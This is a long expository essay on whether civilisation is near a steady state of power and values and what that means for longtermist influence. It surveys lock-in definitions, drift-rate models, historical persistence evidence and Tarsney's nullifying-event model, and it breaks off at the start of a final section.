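# Is civilisation close to a steady state, and what would that mean for influencing the long-run future?

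## What a steady state of civilisation is

A steady state of civilisation is a condition in which the distribution of power and values no longer changes in ways that matter for the long run. Officials and fashions would still change, but the same powers would decide the large questions by the same values for millions of years or more. Extinction also counts as a steady state, since nobody would be left to change anything. Whether civilisation will ever reach a steady state is an open question. Some philosophers think it may do so within decades or a century or two, soon enough for people alive today to influence the long-run future by affecting which steady state it reaches.

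Interest in the question comes mostly from longtermism, the view that people should be particularly concerned to make the far future go well. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend the stronger view that impact on the far future (everything from about a century from now) is the most important feature of what people do today. They start from how much time may be left. Recorded history covers 5,000 years. If humanity lasts only as long as a typical mammalian species, it has over 200,000 years to go. The Earth may stay habitable for another billion years, and stars will go on forming for trillions.

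Nobody knows which of these spans is right, so Greaves and MacAskill use expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Very large outcomes can contribute a lot to this sum even when they are unlikely. For example, a future with 10 billion people per century for a million years would contain 100 trillion lives. Adding a 1 per cent chance of a future with a trillion beings per century for 100 million years raises the expected number of lives about a hundredfold.

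Suppose civilisation lasts another million years and reaches a steady state after the first thousand. The steady state would take up 99.9 per cent of the remaining time, and whether it is good or bad would matter more than almost anything that happens before it. An action today can improve the steady state only if its effects last until it begins. Often they will not, because later events undo or outweigh them. Longtermists call this washing out.

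To describe effects that would not fade over time, Greaves and MacAskill represent every possible condition of the world at one moment as a point in an enormous space, and history as a path through it. A persistent state is a region of that space where the world, once there, has an extremely long expected stay. The world can change within the region and may still be able to leave it. If the chance of leaving is one in a million each year, the expected stay is a million years. Humanity's survival is already a persistent state by this definition, whoever is in charge. A steady state is narrower because it also requires power and values to have settled.

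### How history might settle

In *How can we influence the long-term future?*, Tobias Baumann describes human history as a continuous shift in the relative power of different value systems and in how the agents who hold them interact. For example, when an empire converts to a new religion or a republic replaces a monarchy, some values gain power and others lose it. This shifting may eventually stop, leaving civilisation in a steady state, and Baumann classifies the possible steady states by who holds power.

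A steady state could be a singleton, a single decision-maker with all decisive power. Its values need not be those of one person or party, since a world government that carries out a negotiated agreement would also qualify. Power could instead stay divided among several stable centres with different values, which Baumann calls a multipolar outcome. If those centres cooperate fully, they pursue a compromise that leaves each better off, and he treats the result as equivalent to a singleton with compromise values. Otherwise, their rivalry or open conflict becomes part of the steady state. The third possibility is extinction, which he describes as a situation where no actor can shape the universe according to its values. This description also covers a remnant of humanity that could never rebuild civilisation.

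The scheme covers who rules and whether they get along, but not what they want. It puts two singletons with opposite aims in the same category, even though they could differ more from each other morally than either does from a divided world.

Baumann says it is unclear whether a steady state will ever occur. He recommends acting as though one other than extinction will occur, on what he calls precautionary grounds, because we should favour the hypotheses under which our actions would achieve more. In a footnote, he mentions that history might run in a loop, but he finds this less plausible and sets it aside.

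Bostrom (2009) points out in *The Future of Humanity* that any closed system with a finite number of possible states must eventually either come to rest in one of them or enter a loop. A system with a thousand possible states, for example, runs out of new ones after a thousand steps. This gives little reason to expect civilisation to loop within any period worth planning for, because the result doesn't specify when repetition would begin, and the world has so many possible conditions that it could take far longer. Bostrom notes that the roughly 200,000 years of human existence are far too few for our species to have passed through all the conditions open to it.

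Bostrom also considers a cycle in which civilisation collapses and recovers without end. He argues that this would need a finely tuned cause. It would have to bring down every advanced civilisation, including those that foresaw it and tried to prevent it, because otherwise one would eventually escape the cycle. Yet it could never be strong enough to wipe out humanity. An endless cycle is conceivable, but he expects that over many rounds it would break, ending in extinction, a stable civilisation, or a transformation of the human condition.

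The remaining possibility is that change neither stops nor repeats. Holden Karnofsky, author of the blog Cold Takes, takes it seriously in *Weak point in "most important century"*, where he divides the long-run future into three kinds. In the first, governments make permanent whatever features of society they choose. In the second, military competition never ends, but it predictably leads to the most ambitious, hard-working and aggressive beings populating most of the galaxy. In the third, which he calls true dynamism, events stay unpredictable and important for billions of years.

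The competitive future fits awkwardly into Baumann's scheme. Territory constantly changes hands, so power has not settled in the ordinary sense, but the values of those who hold it have settled because competition removes anyone with different values. Changes of ownership make no difference to what the galaxy is like, so this can reasonably be called a steady state. True dynamism is the exception, though Karnofsky suggests it might need deliberate protection through measures that block both permanent regimes and runaway competition. If those measures held, the rule that keeps the future open would itself be permanent.

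### Technological maturity and the economist's steady state

Technological maturity is the point at which civilisation has invented essentially every important technology. Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture gives a reason to expect it. The conjecture is that civilisation will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless research and development effectively cease. This could be false, because some technologies might be physically possible but too hard to develop with any amount of effort, and others might never be developed.

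Even if the conjecture holds, a mature civilisation need not be in a steady state. As Bostrom notes, having a capability does not determine whether or how anyone will use it. Two civilisations with identical tools could pursue opposite ends, and a mature civilisation could go on fighting over who rules it. A steady state could also arrive long before maturity, for example through extinction next year or a world regime that stopped research and kept everything as it was. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, think a civilisation on Earth could remain stable for millions of years in complete stagnation, though it would need better technology to outlive the planet. Maturity matters here chiefly because new inventions, a long-standing source of upheaval, would stop arriving.

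Economists use "steady state" for something else again. In the growth model that Robert Solow introduced in 1956, an economy reaches its steady state when saving is just enough to maintain the existing ratio of capital to labour. In symbols,

s·f(k) = (n + g + δ)·k,

where k is capital per unit of effective labour (labour adjusted for how productive technology makes it), f(k) is the output that this capital yields, s is the share of output saved, n is population growth, g is the rate of technological progress and δ is the rate at which capital wears out. At that point k stops changing, but income per person goes on rising at the rate g for as long as technology improves. An economy can therefore be in a steady state and grow for ever. Power and values do not appear in the equation. A revolution could change both and leave the economy on the same path, and a tyranny could last a million years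 while its economy rose and fell.

### Three definitions of lock-in

Lock-in is the most common term in this literature. It is an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely than before. Such events may lead to a steady state, which is a condition. Baumann uses the two terms interchangeably, but it is useful to distinguish the event from the condition. Writers have defined lock-in in different ways, so the same future may count as locked in under one definition but not another. The choice of definition also affects what would count as evidence that a steady state is close.

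The philosopher Toby Ord sees lock-in as the mechanism of existential catastrophe. In *The precipice* (2020), he writes that losing humanity's potential means getting locked into a bad set of futures, and he lists a world without humans, a world that can never regain civilisation, and an unrecoverable dystopia. His test, quoted in a footnote in MacAskill's essay series for Forethought, is whether key aspects of civilisation's future have become "almost impossible to change". *What is lock-in*, a survey of definitions from the group Formation Research, reports that one of Ord's dystopias is a world that nobody wants, where the structure of society prevents people from coordinating to leave it.

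Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman object that "impossible to change" doesn't specify who is unable to make the change. Answering that requires saying which options each agent has, which is hard when some agents are artificial minds designed to dislike certain changes. They instead define lock-in by what an observer could predict. A feature of the world locks in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then, and far fewer outcomes have more than a trivial probability afterwards. Suppose ten possible world constitutions each have a 10 per cent chance of prevailing. If a war then leaves two of them with a 49 per cent chance each and the other eight sharing the remaining 2 per cent, lock-in has occurred, even though neither of the two is yet in force.

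The probabilities in this definition are those an imaginary observer would assign after watching millions of civilisations like ours. This observer would still have to treat things like the weather and the DNA of future people as random. People today can also be uncertain about what the observer's probabilities would be. For example, someone can be 50 per cent confident that an institution is very stable, meaning that the observer would give it a very high probability of lasting.

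Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are most concerned with the values of the powerful. They use "global value lock-in" to mean a state in which all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller subset of those originally possible, and it is very unlikely that any of them will later adopt values from outside it. Lock-in need not last forever, so a state that ended after a billion years, on contact with an alien civilisation, would still qualify.

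William MacAskill prefers to avoid the term "lock-in". In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he calls the definition in *AGI and Lock-in* the best he knows, but argues that it describes a high degree of something more ordinary, which he calls persistent path-dependence. An effect counts as persistently path-dependent if it could easily not have happened had history gone differently, if in expectation it lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and if it predictably changes how good one should expect the future to be.

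Part of his case is that "notable" uncertainty and a "significant" reduction have no sharp boundaries, so nothing separates lock-in from lesser forms of path-dependence. His own forecast treats the matter as one of degree: he expects the variance in the value of the future to shrink by about a third this century. If V is the value of the future and X is everything that happens this century, a standard identity divides today's uncertainty in two:

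Var(V) = E[Var(V | X)] + Var(E[V | X]).

The first term on the right is the uncertainty that will remain, on average, in 2100. The second is the uncertainty that this century's events will resolve, which is a third of the total by MacAskill's figure. This measure treats lock-in as a matter of degree, since the share resolved in a century can be small or large.

He also has practical objections to the term "lock-in". Readers of his drafts found it confusing, according to another of his footnotes, and he thinks it can lead people to underestimate how much they could achieve through smaller shifts in civilisation's course. *Here Are The Pathways*, a later post from Formation Research, accepts that his term may be more precise but keeps "lock-in" because it is short and gets the point across.

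### Hard cases

The obvious way to define a steady state is as a condition that stays the same. *What is lock-in* uses roughly this definition, counting a feature as locked in if it remains constant, within reasonable error bounds, over a long interval. The Great Wall of China and the Pyramids of Giza, which are some 4,500 years old, would both count, so the post adds that only some features matter, such as values, ideologies and the structures through which people make decisions.

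A society can be in a steady state even if its condition keeps changing. MacAskill gives the example of a society trapped in cycles of boom and bust, which may be as hard to escape as any dictatorship. The definition in *AGI and Lock-in* covers this case, since the set of likely futures has shrunk to the cycle. Ord's definition also applies if nobody can end the swings. The cycle is a steady state if power and values have settled, as when every bust ruins small savers and returns the same families to office. It is not one if each bust brings in a new faction with new aims.

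By Ord's wording, a society is not locked in if its rulers could free their subjects or adopt another creed at any time but never will. MacAskill regards this as a serious fault, because such rulers are among the central cases the concept exists to describe. A definition based on probability covers them, but only if their chance of changing course stays extremely low for a very long time. A regime with one chance in a hundred of relenting in any given century has a chance of about 2 in 10⁴⁴ of lasting a million years. With one chance in a million per century, it has a 99 per cent chance. A regime could therefore look immovable to everyone living under it and still be far from a steady state. MacAskill allows for this when he discusses a newly established world dictator, who might later give up power or think hard about his values. The range of possible futures would then remain open in principle,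 even though the dictator's rise had made a permanent tyranny more likely.

Definitions based on probability have a different problem, which is that they don't account for why a society is unlikely to change. One society might have debated its values for centuries and still welcome dissent, and be unlikely to change its mind, but only because it has already heard the arguments. Another might have hastily written one leader's opinions into machinery that nobody can alter. A forecaster would call both unlikely to change, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concede that their definition does not distinguish between them. Ord's definition does, because the first society is still able to change.

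Both societies are in a steady state, so the term doesn't imply that the condition is good or bad. They differ in what could still change them. *AGI and Lock-in* describes how an institution can be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. In the thoughtful society, lock-in may also have no clear date. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe a group that first makes its world safe and then slowly grows more confident in its values over hundreds of years.

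The hardest case for the idea of a steady state is a dominant country whose institutions keep changing. MacAskill imagines that either the United States or China comes to dominate the world after the creation of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. The winner's system of government might then change dramatically over the following ages, but he still thinks which country won could make a lasting difference to the expected value of the future. If so, path-dependence can persist even if civilisation never reaches a steady state, and present actions could still matter for the very long run.

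Baumann accepts that this is logically possible but doubts that anyone could do it on purpose, because a change that permanently alters history without leading to a steady state is very hard to steer in a predictable direction. Their disagreement is about foresight. The steady state loses its special importance if we can say in advance which hegemon's descendants would govern better after a million years of reforms. Otherwise, it is the main thing that would make an early influence both last and keep its direction. Baumann's view seems easier to defend for the distant future, since each reform adds another chance for the original difference to fade or reverse.

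### Near in years and near in changes

A steady state is near, in the plain sense, if it will arrive within a century or two. Baumann guesses that, if humanity survives, civilisation is less than 50 per cent likely to reach one within 1,000 years. One can also measure the distance by how much change still has to happen first, and the two measures may differ enormously.

They would differ if history sped up. Baumann imagines that whole-brain emulation, which would run a working copy of a human mind on a computer, or powerful biological enhancement could pack the equivalent of thousands of years of history at the present pace into a short period. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect a similar speed-up from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any given person. Transistors can send signals orders of magnitude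 faster than neurons, and faster thinking would speed up technological progress and the social processes behind most wars and shifts of power. If such events sped up in proportion, biological humans would live through a great deal of turmoil in a single year. Karnofsky makes the same point about digital people, for whom a lot of time could pass before this century ends.

Civilisation could therefore be fifty years from a steady state and still go through as many inventions, wars and changes of regime before reaching it as it has since the Bronze Age. A civilisation could also stagnate for 2,000 years before settling into its steady state, in which case it would change little over that long period.

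Both measures matter to people who want to influence the outcome. If the wait is short in years, they may still be alive and able to correct their mistakes when power and values settle, but their work has to survive just as many upheavals. Baumann nevertheless counts a compressed history as good news for their influence. A reader disagreed in the comments below his post, arguing that if events move too fast for ordinary humans, the most likely reason is that ordinary humans have lost most of their power. In that case, the reader argued, setting up a society of emulated minds so that it turns out well might be no easier than arranging for our own society to go well over the next thousand years. Baumann replied that humans might keep control by using AI as a tool, and that the starting conditions of a new kind of society might be easier to shape than those of an old one. He added that it was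 not clear how strong these arguments are.

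## Why influence would be greater if a steady state were near

The argument that people would have more influence if a steady state were near has four premises:

1. Most of the future's value lies after the steady state begins.
2. A change made before then affects that value only if it lasts until the steady state begins and helps to determine what it is like.
3. Changes made before then tend to wash out.
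4. A shorter wait leaves less time for this to happen.

If these are true, the same effort does more expected good when the wait is short.

The first premise depends on how long a steady state could last. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord draws the future as a curve whose height is the value of humanity at each moment. The area under the curve is the total value of the future, and the value of an action is how much it changes that area. A reform that makes a million-year steady state slightly better adds about 14,000 times as much value as one that makes the world better by the same amount at each moment for 70 years.

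A change can stop making a difference in two ways. Later events may reverse it, as when a new government repeals a law. Or the same change might have happened later anyway, so making it early has no effect after that date. Suppose a campaign wins women the vote in 1900, in a country that would otherwise have granted it in 1930. The campaign makes a difference for only 30 years, even if women keep the vote forever. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney therefore counts a difference as lasting only if the new condition persists and the old one would also have persisted without intervention.

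Extinction is the clearest exception to washing out because it is irreversible. It could also happen in our own time, and people could act together to prevent it. Ord therefore treats reducing the risk as an action whose expected value grows with the size of the whole future. But preventing extinction is less permanent than causing it, as Baumann notes in a footnote to *How can we influence the long-term future?*, since the survivors might die out later for some other reason. If a steady state is far away, he writes, most of the risk of extinction comes from later dangers that nobody can yet foresee, and people today may have little influence over them.

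### A simple model

The argument can be written as a sum over possible waiting times:

Expected value = D × Σ p(T) × a(T) × e^(−rT).

T is the number of years until the steady state begins, p(T) is the probability of a wait of that length, and a(T) is the effect one can have in that time. The drift rate, r, is the yearly chance that later events undo a change made today, so e^(−rT) is the chance that the change survives for T years. D is the difference in value between a better and a worse steady state, which would be zero if only one steady state were possible.

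Suppose, for illustration only, that there is a 10 per cent chance that the steady state is 50 years away and a 90 per cent chance that it is 1,000 years away. Suppose also that a(T) is 1 in both cases, so that the length of the wait does not affect what one can do at the outset.

With a drift rate of 1 per cent a year, 61 per cent of an effect survives for 50 years and 0.005 per cent survives for 1,000. The near case accounts for over 99.9 per cent of the expected value, even though it is unlikely. With a drift rate of 0.1 per cent, 95 per cent survives for 50 years and 37 per cent for 1,000, and the near case accounts for only about 22 per cent of the expected value. The two cases contribute equally when the drift rate is about 0.23 per cent a year, at which half of an effect survives for 300 years.

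Any positive drift rate makes a short wait better than a long one, but how much better depends heavily on the rate. In the example, the same effort does about 13,000 times as much good with the short wait if r is 1 per cent, and 2.6 times as much if r is 0.1 per cent.

Faster drift increases the near case's share of the total expected value only by shrinking the far case. The total falls from 43 per cent of D at the lower drift rate to 6 per cent at the higher one. Slow drift is therefore better for people who want to influence the long run, even though it gives them less reason to concentrate on a near steady state.

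Compressing history gives no advantage in this model. Packing a thousand years of drift at 1 per cent a year into 50 years would raise the yearly rate to 20 per cent, and an effect would be just as unlikely to survive.

D depends on how long the steady state lasts. Suppose a reform makes every year better by the same amount for as long as it survives, and the steady state has a one-in-a-million chance each year of ending. If r is 1 per cent until the steady state begins, a reform made 50 years beforehand has an expected 607,000 years of effect. A reform made 1,000 years beforehand has about 145, of which 100 come before the steady state. In this second case, most of the reform's expected effect comes before the steady state, even though nearly all of the future's value lies within it.

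### Other ways for an effect to fade

At a constant drift rate, an effect's chance of surviving shrinks exponentially over time. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism* that this compounding leaves a good effect with a negligible chance of lasting a billion years. If an effect has an even chance of surviving each century, its chance of lasting that long is less than one in 10^1,000,000. A steady state would stop or greatly slow the compounding, but it would have to be very stable for an effect to last a billion years. Even if the chance of losing the effect were 1 per cent per million years, its chance of surviving that long would be only 0.004 per cent.

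Drift need not happen at a constant rate, and people may not know the rate. Suppose someone thinks that r is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent. They should average the chances of survival under the two rates, which gives the near case 32 per cent of the expected value. Averaging the rates themselves, to get 0.55 per cent, would wrongly give it 95 per cent, because almost all the chance of survival at 1,000 years comes from the possibility that drift is slow. Tarsney explains in a footnote that, in general, the longer a difference has lasted, the more reason there is to think that events which would remove it are rare.

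Later events can also make an early effect less likely to matter without shrinking it on average. Tarsney imagines a society whose moral values wander at random, equally likely to improve or worsen in each period. If an early effort improves these values by one step, their expected position is one step better at every later date, because nothing pulls them back. Suppose the society eventually settles into a good steady state if its values are then above some midpoint, and a bad one otherwise. If it starts near the midpoint, the chance that one early step decides the result falls roughly with the square root of the waiting time. A wait 20 times as long therefore reduces influence by a factor of about 4.5, a far smaller reduction than constant drift of 1 per cent a year would cause.

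In *The scope of longtermism*, the philosopher David Thorstad uses "washing out" in a different sense, to mean that an action's possible good and bad effects largely cancel when one calculates its expected value. Someone driving down a road, for example, might crash into the future founder of a world government, but might equally crash into her chief opponent. The sack of Carthage changed the course of Western history, but Thorstad thinks it is still very hard to say whether for better or worse. Such effects may last for thousands of years even though nobody could have had a good reason to aim for them.

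Webb (2021), in *Formalising the "washing out hypothesis"*, offers a model in which effects become harder to predict the further ahead one looks. An altruist starts with no expectation that an action will do either good or harm, and then receives a forecast of its effects. The forecast contains more noise for later dates, so the altruist should give it less weight. The weight is

1 / (1 + N(t)/S),

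where N(t) is the variance of the noise at time t and S is the variance of the effects that the altruist thought possible beforehand. If N(t) grows in proportion to time, the weight falls quickly at first and then ever more slowly. Suppose it halves in the first 69 years, as an effect does with constant drift of 1 per cent. After 1,000 years it is still 6.5 per cent, compared with 0.005 per cent under constant drift.

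The table applies these patterns to the same example, with a 10 per cent chance of a 50-year wait and a 90 per cent chance of a 1,000-year wait.

| How influence fades | Influence with a 1,000-year wait, relative to a 50-year wait | Near case's share of expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Constant drift of 1% a year | 0.007% | Over 99.9% |
| Forecast noise growing in proportion to time | 11% | 50% |
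| Random wandering around a midpoint | 22% | 33% |
| Equal chances of 1% and 0.1% drift | 24% | 32% |
| Constant drift of 0.1% a year | 39% | 22% |

In every row, the near case's share is larger than its 10 per cent probability, so the argument is still right about the direction of the effect. That share is overwhelming only when drift is fast and stays fast for centuries.

### Historical evidence on the drift rate

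Nobody has measured a drift rate for civilisation as a whole, but historians and economists have studied how long particular changes last. The best-controlled evidence comes from American referendums. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023), traced the history of more than 800 state policies put to close votes since 1900, comparing those that barely passed with those that barely failed. Since chance largely determines the result of very close votes, later differences between the two groups are probably due to the vote itself.

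A century later, just under 80 per cent of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40 per cent of those that narrowly failed. The vote still made a difference of about 40 percentage points. If it made a difference of 100 points at first, the average drift rate over the century was about 0.9 per cent a year. Much of this drift was of the second kind, in which the change comes later anyway, since many of the rejected proposals passed within a few decades. After that the gap narrowed much more slowly. Freitas-Groff suggests that this is because people stop paying attention to an issue once the vote is over, so the outcome stands whether or not the public would still choose it.

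National constitutions seem to be more fragile. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton report in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* that only half last more than nineteen years. This half-life corresponds to a constant drift rate of about 3.6 per cent a year, at which 16 per cent of constitutions would survive for 50 years. That rate probably overstates how fast their effects disappear, because a new constitution can keep much of the old one. Elkins and colleagues also find that some design features substantially reduce a constitution's risk of being replaced, so people can to some extent choose a lower drift rate by choosing what to change and how to protect it. Baumann hopes for something similar from moral advocacy, which could matter even when a steady state is far off if some values are hard to dislodge.

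Thorstad reviews research on whether historical events had lasting effects, and finds that surprisingly few did. Half a century after American bombing in Japan and Vietnam, the most heavily bombed areas did not differ significantly from the least bombed in population, poverty or consumption. Hiroshima and Nagasaki regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Some studies do report effects lasting centuries. They link the plough to a sharper division of labour between men and women, the African slave trade to lower social trust, and the medieval Catholic Church to psychological traits common in the West. Other researchers dispute many of these findings. Thorstad adds that most of these events also had comparably important immediate effects, so they are poor examples of actions that matter mainly for their distant consequences.

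The bombing studies are less relevant to a steady state than they seem, because population and consumption can recover while power and values stay changed. Thorstad acknowledges that the atomic bombings had the significant long-term effect of ending a major war. The referendums are closer to the kind of change that matters, but they took place in states whose basic political system lasted throughout the period. Over a wait of 1,000 years, that system would have a long time in which to collapse.

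The evidence suggests that a drift rate of around 1 per cent a year, or higher, is reasonable for ordinary political changes in their first decades. At that rate, a 50-year wait is considerably better than a 200-year one. But the evidence does not justify extending the rate over 1,000 years, because the gap between passed and failed referendums closed more slowly in later decades and, if even a few of the disputed findings about the distant past are correct, some changes last far longer than most. The 99.9 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to how much attention the near case deserves.

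### Why sooner is not always better

If a steady state began next week, hardly anyone could influence it, because people need time to understand what is happening, acquire skills and persuade others. Setting a(T) to 1 in the worked example left this out.

Suppose instead that a(T) = 1 − e^(−T/20). With this formula, the effect one can have grows from nothing to 39 per cent of its maximum after 10 years and 92 per cent after 50. Influence on a steady state T years away is then

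(1 − e^(−T/20)) × e^(−rT).

The first factor rises with time and the second falls. If r is 1 per cent, their product is greatest when e^(−T/20) equals 1/6, at about 36 years. Influence at that distance is 58 per cent of what it would be with unlimited preparation and no drift. It is about as low for a steady state 10 years away (36 per cent) as for one 100 years away (37 per cent).

The best distance depends on the assumptions. It rises to about 79 years if the drift rate is 0.1 per cent, because there is less to lose by waiting, and falls to about 15 years if people can prepare four times as fast. It may also differ from person to person, since a head of government might achieve in months what would take a student decades. Time and foresight may not be enough, however. Baumann remarks that an altruist in 1700 would have struggled to alter the result of the industrial revolution, even if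 told what was going to happen.

Baumann suggested a similar distance in an exchange below his 2019 post. He had written that he saw no very plausible way for a steady state to be very close, and was sceptical that advanced AI was imminent. A reader pointed out that the article he linked to argued only against AI arriving within 10 years. The reader added that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes civilisation on a very large scale, would still be very close by historical standards if it came in 30 or 40 years, and that people could probably influence it in some ways. Baumann accepted the point and said that "perhaps something like 30-40 years out offers the best shot", though he called the matter very unclear.

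He thought a steady state was more likely somewhat further in the future than in the next few years, but that people would have less influence over it the further away it was. This reason does not depend on preparation. In the model, it corresponds to a peak in p(T) × e^(−rT). If p(T) grew in proportion to T over the coming decades, the product would peak at 1/r years. A peak at 35 years would then need a drift rate of nearly 3 per cent a year, well above the rate that gives 36 years in the previous example, and the two figures are similar only by coincidence.

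The two calculations also have different purposes. Allowing for preparation helps estimate how much someone could do if the steady state were a given distance away. Baumann's reasoning is about which distance to plan for when nobody knows the true one, so its conclusion changes with the evidence about timing, including evidence about AI. A steady state five years away could be easy to influence for someone already in the right position, yet too improbable to plan around. A full calculation would multiply all three factors.

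### Tarsney's model of nullifying events

Tarsney built the most detailed model of how lasting differences disappear. He asks whether $1 million would do more expected good if spent on health in poor countries or on reducing the risk that human civilisation is destroyed. He assumes the health programme would provide 10,000 years of healthy life.

For the other option, he makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that a million dollars raises humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He gets this figure by supposing that humanity could raise that chance by one percentage point if everyone worked on nothing else for the whole period. A million dollars buys about 20,000 hours of work, or two trillionths of the total hours.

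The model starts counting benefits after the first thousand years. From then on, what Tarsney calls exogenous nullifying events can remove the difference the money made. A negative event destroys the civilisation that the earlier effort had saved. A positive event replaces humanity if it has died out, for example when another intelligent species evolves on Earth or settlers arrive from elsewhere. These events occur at an average rate of r per year, so the chance that none has happened by time t is e^(−rt).

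In the first version of the model, humanity spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light. The expected value of the money is

p × ∫ (v + w × n(t)) × e^(−rt) dt,

where p is the increase in the chance of survival, v is the value produced on Earth each year, w is the value produced around each settled star and n(t) is the number of stars settled by time t. The volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius, so n(t) grows roughly with the cube of time. Tarsney assumes that each star supports 300 million people on average, with lives about as good as happy lives today.

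Reducing the risk of destruction does more good than the health programme if r is below about 0.000135 a year, or one nullifying event every 7,400 years. At one event every 10,000 years, spending on risk reduction does 3.3 times as much good as the health programme. At one every 100,000 years, it does about 33,000 times as much, because civilisation has time to settle many more stars before the difference disappears.

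Tarsney calls the second version the "steady state model". In it, humanity never settles other stars, and civilisation produces the same value every year for up to 500 million years. This resembles the economist's steady state with zero growth, but power and values could still be changing.

The threshold is far stricter without expansion. Nullifying events must happen less than about once every 83 million years, a rate of 0.000000012 a year. Tarsney notes that the chance of another intelligent species evolving on Earth might alone exceed this. But the threshold depends on the pessimistic inputs. If the money raised the chance of survival by one in ten billion, and future civilisation produced 100 times as much value each year as today's, the threshold would rise to 0.006 a year, or about one event every 170 years.

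Uncertainty makes a large difference here too. Tarsney thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of space settlement below one in a thousand. He thinks the same about the chance that, if settlement happens, nullifying events occur no more than once every million years. With these two small probabilities, the money does at least 47 times as much expected good as the health programme. Adding small chances of faster expansion and vastly larger populations raises the figure to about 160 billion times.

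Tarsney is uneasy about winning the argument this way, because most of the advantage might come from a combination of assumptions with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less, and many people doubt that such tiny chances should decide what anyone does. He says people can reasonably disagree about the probabilities, and someone who thinks space settlement and a very stable civilisation are likely would rely much less on tiny chances. The same worry applies to the argument from a near steady state, but less strongly if the probability of such a state is around 10 per cent, as in the worked example. One person's chance of affecting the result could still be minute.

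Tarsney concludes that reducing the risk of extinction may do more expected good than reforming institutions or changing social values, because later generations can more easily undo a reform or make it themselves. This follows if the chance of their doing so each year stays constant. If a steady state were near, that chance might be 1 per cent a year until values settled and almost nothing afterwards. A reform that survived the first few decades could then last about as long as civilisation. How near a steady state is therefore matters most to people trying to improve values and institutions, since extinction would be permanent either way.

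## When a near steady state would make present choices matter more

If a steady state is near, later events have less time to undo what people do now, but people may still be unable to do anything useful. Suppose astronomers discovered an asteroid that would wipe out humanity in forty years, and nobody could deflect it or survive the impact. A steady state would be very near, but present choices would make no difference to it.

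For present choices to matter more, Greaves and MacAskill say, there must also be at least two persistent states that differ significantly in value, and the world must not yet be in any of them but might settle into one in the foreseeable future. If people can do something now that raises the chance of a better state rather than a worse one, the effects will not fade quickly. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) compare the world to a golf ball blowing around a putting green in the wind. The ball keeps moving while it is on the turf, but once it falls into a hole it stays there.

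For a choice between two such states, the expected gain from an action is roughly

Gain = Δp × d × L,

where Δp is how much the action raises the probability of the better state, d is how much better that state is each year, and L is how many years it lasts. If L is a million years, raising the probability by one in a million is worth one year of the difference between the two states. The gain disappears if any of these quantities is zero. A near steady state therefore makes present choices matter more only if several conditions hold:

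- More than one steady state is reachable.
- The reachable ones differ greatly in value.
- Which one arrives depends on choices people make now.
- People can tell which choices help.
- Those who care about the outcome have access to those choices.
- The state lasts.

### Five claims about where history is heading

Whether more than one steady state is reachable depends on what drives history in the long run. *AGI and Lock-in* opens with five possible claims about this, which differ greatly in how much present choices could affect the outcome.

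| Claim | What present choices could still decide |
|---|---|
| A. Humanity will almost certainly go extinct within a million years. | When that happens, and what life is like until then |
| B. Darwinian pressures will spread intelligent life through the stars and rapidly push it towards maximal reproduction. | Very little, unless extinction comes first |
| C. Moral reflection will reliably lead intelligent life to one "higher" goal, such as the greatest happiness of all creatures. | Whether anyone survives to do the reflecting |
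| D. It will never be predictable what intelligent beings will choose to do over the following thousand years. | Perhaps a great deal, but in no foreseeable direction |
| E. It is possible to stabilise many features of society for millions or trillions of years, in many different shapes. | Which shape society takes |

If A, B or C is true, the final outcome is more or less fixed already, however soon it arrives. Under B, for example, a movement might win over every government on Earth within fifty years and still lose in the end. If its values made its followers multiply even 0.1 per cent a year more slowly than a rival group did, the ratio of the rival's numbers to theirs would rise about 22,000-fold over 10,000 years. Under A, postponing extinction from the year 3000 to the year 900,000 could still do a lot of good, but people could not choose what comes after it.

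D has the opposite problem. Nothing is fixed, and a small act today might change all of later history, but nobody could have good reason to expect the change to be for the better. There would also be no steady state to influence.

Only E allows several lasting outcomes and leaves the choice between them to early events. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman defend E and consider D unlikely. But E is a claim about what is possible, so it could be true even if history is heading for extinction, maximal reproduction or moral agreement, and they accept that one could reasonably argue that any of these is probable. They add that the future might be less open than E suggests, because almost nobody might want to build an institution whose goal they could not later change, and because most people might reach similar views about what is good if they thought for long enough.

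*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a Forethought paper, argues against relying on such agreement. Its example is an immortal dictator who holds all power. He has no competitors, so evolutionary pressure does not limit what he can do, and society will depend mainly on what he wants. He might learn what is morally best and not care, or he might avoid learning it so that he never changes his mind.

The same paper considers a more hopeful argument based on wealth. Suppose a person's satisfaction is

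U = f(x) + g(y),

where x is spending on oneself and y is spending on moral aims. Extra personal luxuries soon add very little to f, while g keeps rising in proportion to spending. Someone rich enough would then spend almost all additional money on moral aims, even with only a slight concern for them. In a vastly richer future, nearly everyone might do this. The difficulty is that their moral aims might be mistaken, and they could fill the galaxy with temples to a favoured god. Some selfish wants, such as living as long as possible, may also never run out.

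A reader of *Against Maxipok*, a forum summary of the paper, replied that people who want to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, should tend to agree as they pool their evidence. The reader accepted that this would not work for people with more specific aims. If one person wants to help chickens and another wants to help cows, sharing information will not settle their dispute. Convergence therefore requires powerful people to care about being right and to keep listening to arguments. A single ruler who did neither could bring about a different steady state, so more than one is probably reachable.

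### How much better one outcome is than another

If two dynasties were fighting for permanent control of the world and both would govern in the same way, the result would matter enormously to them but hardly at all to anyone else.

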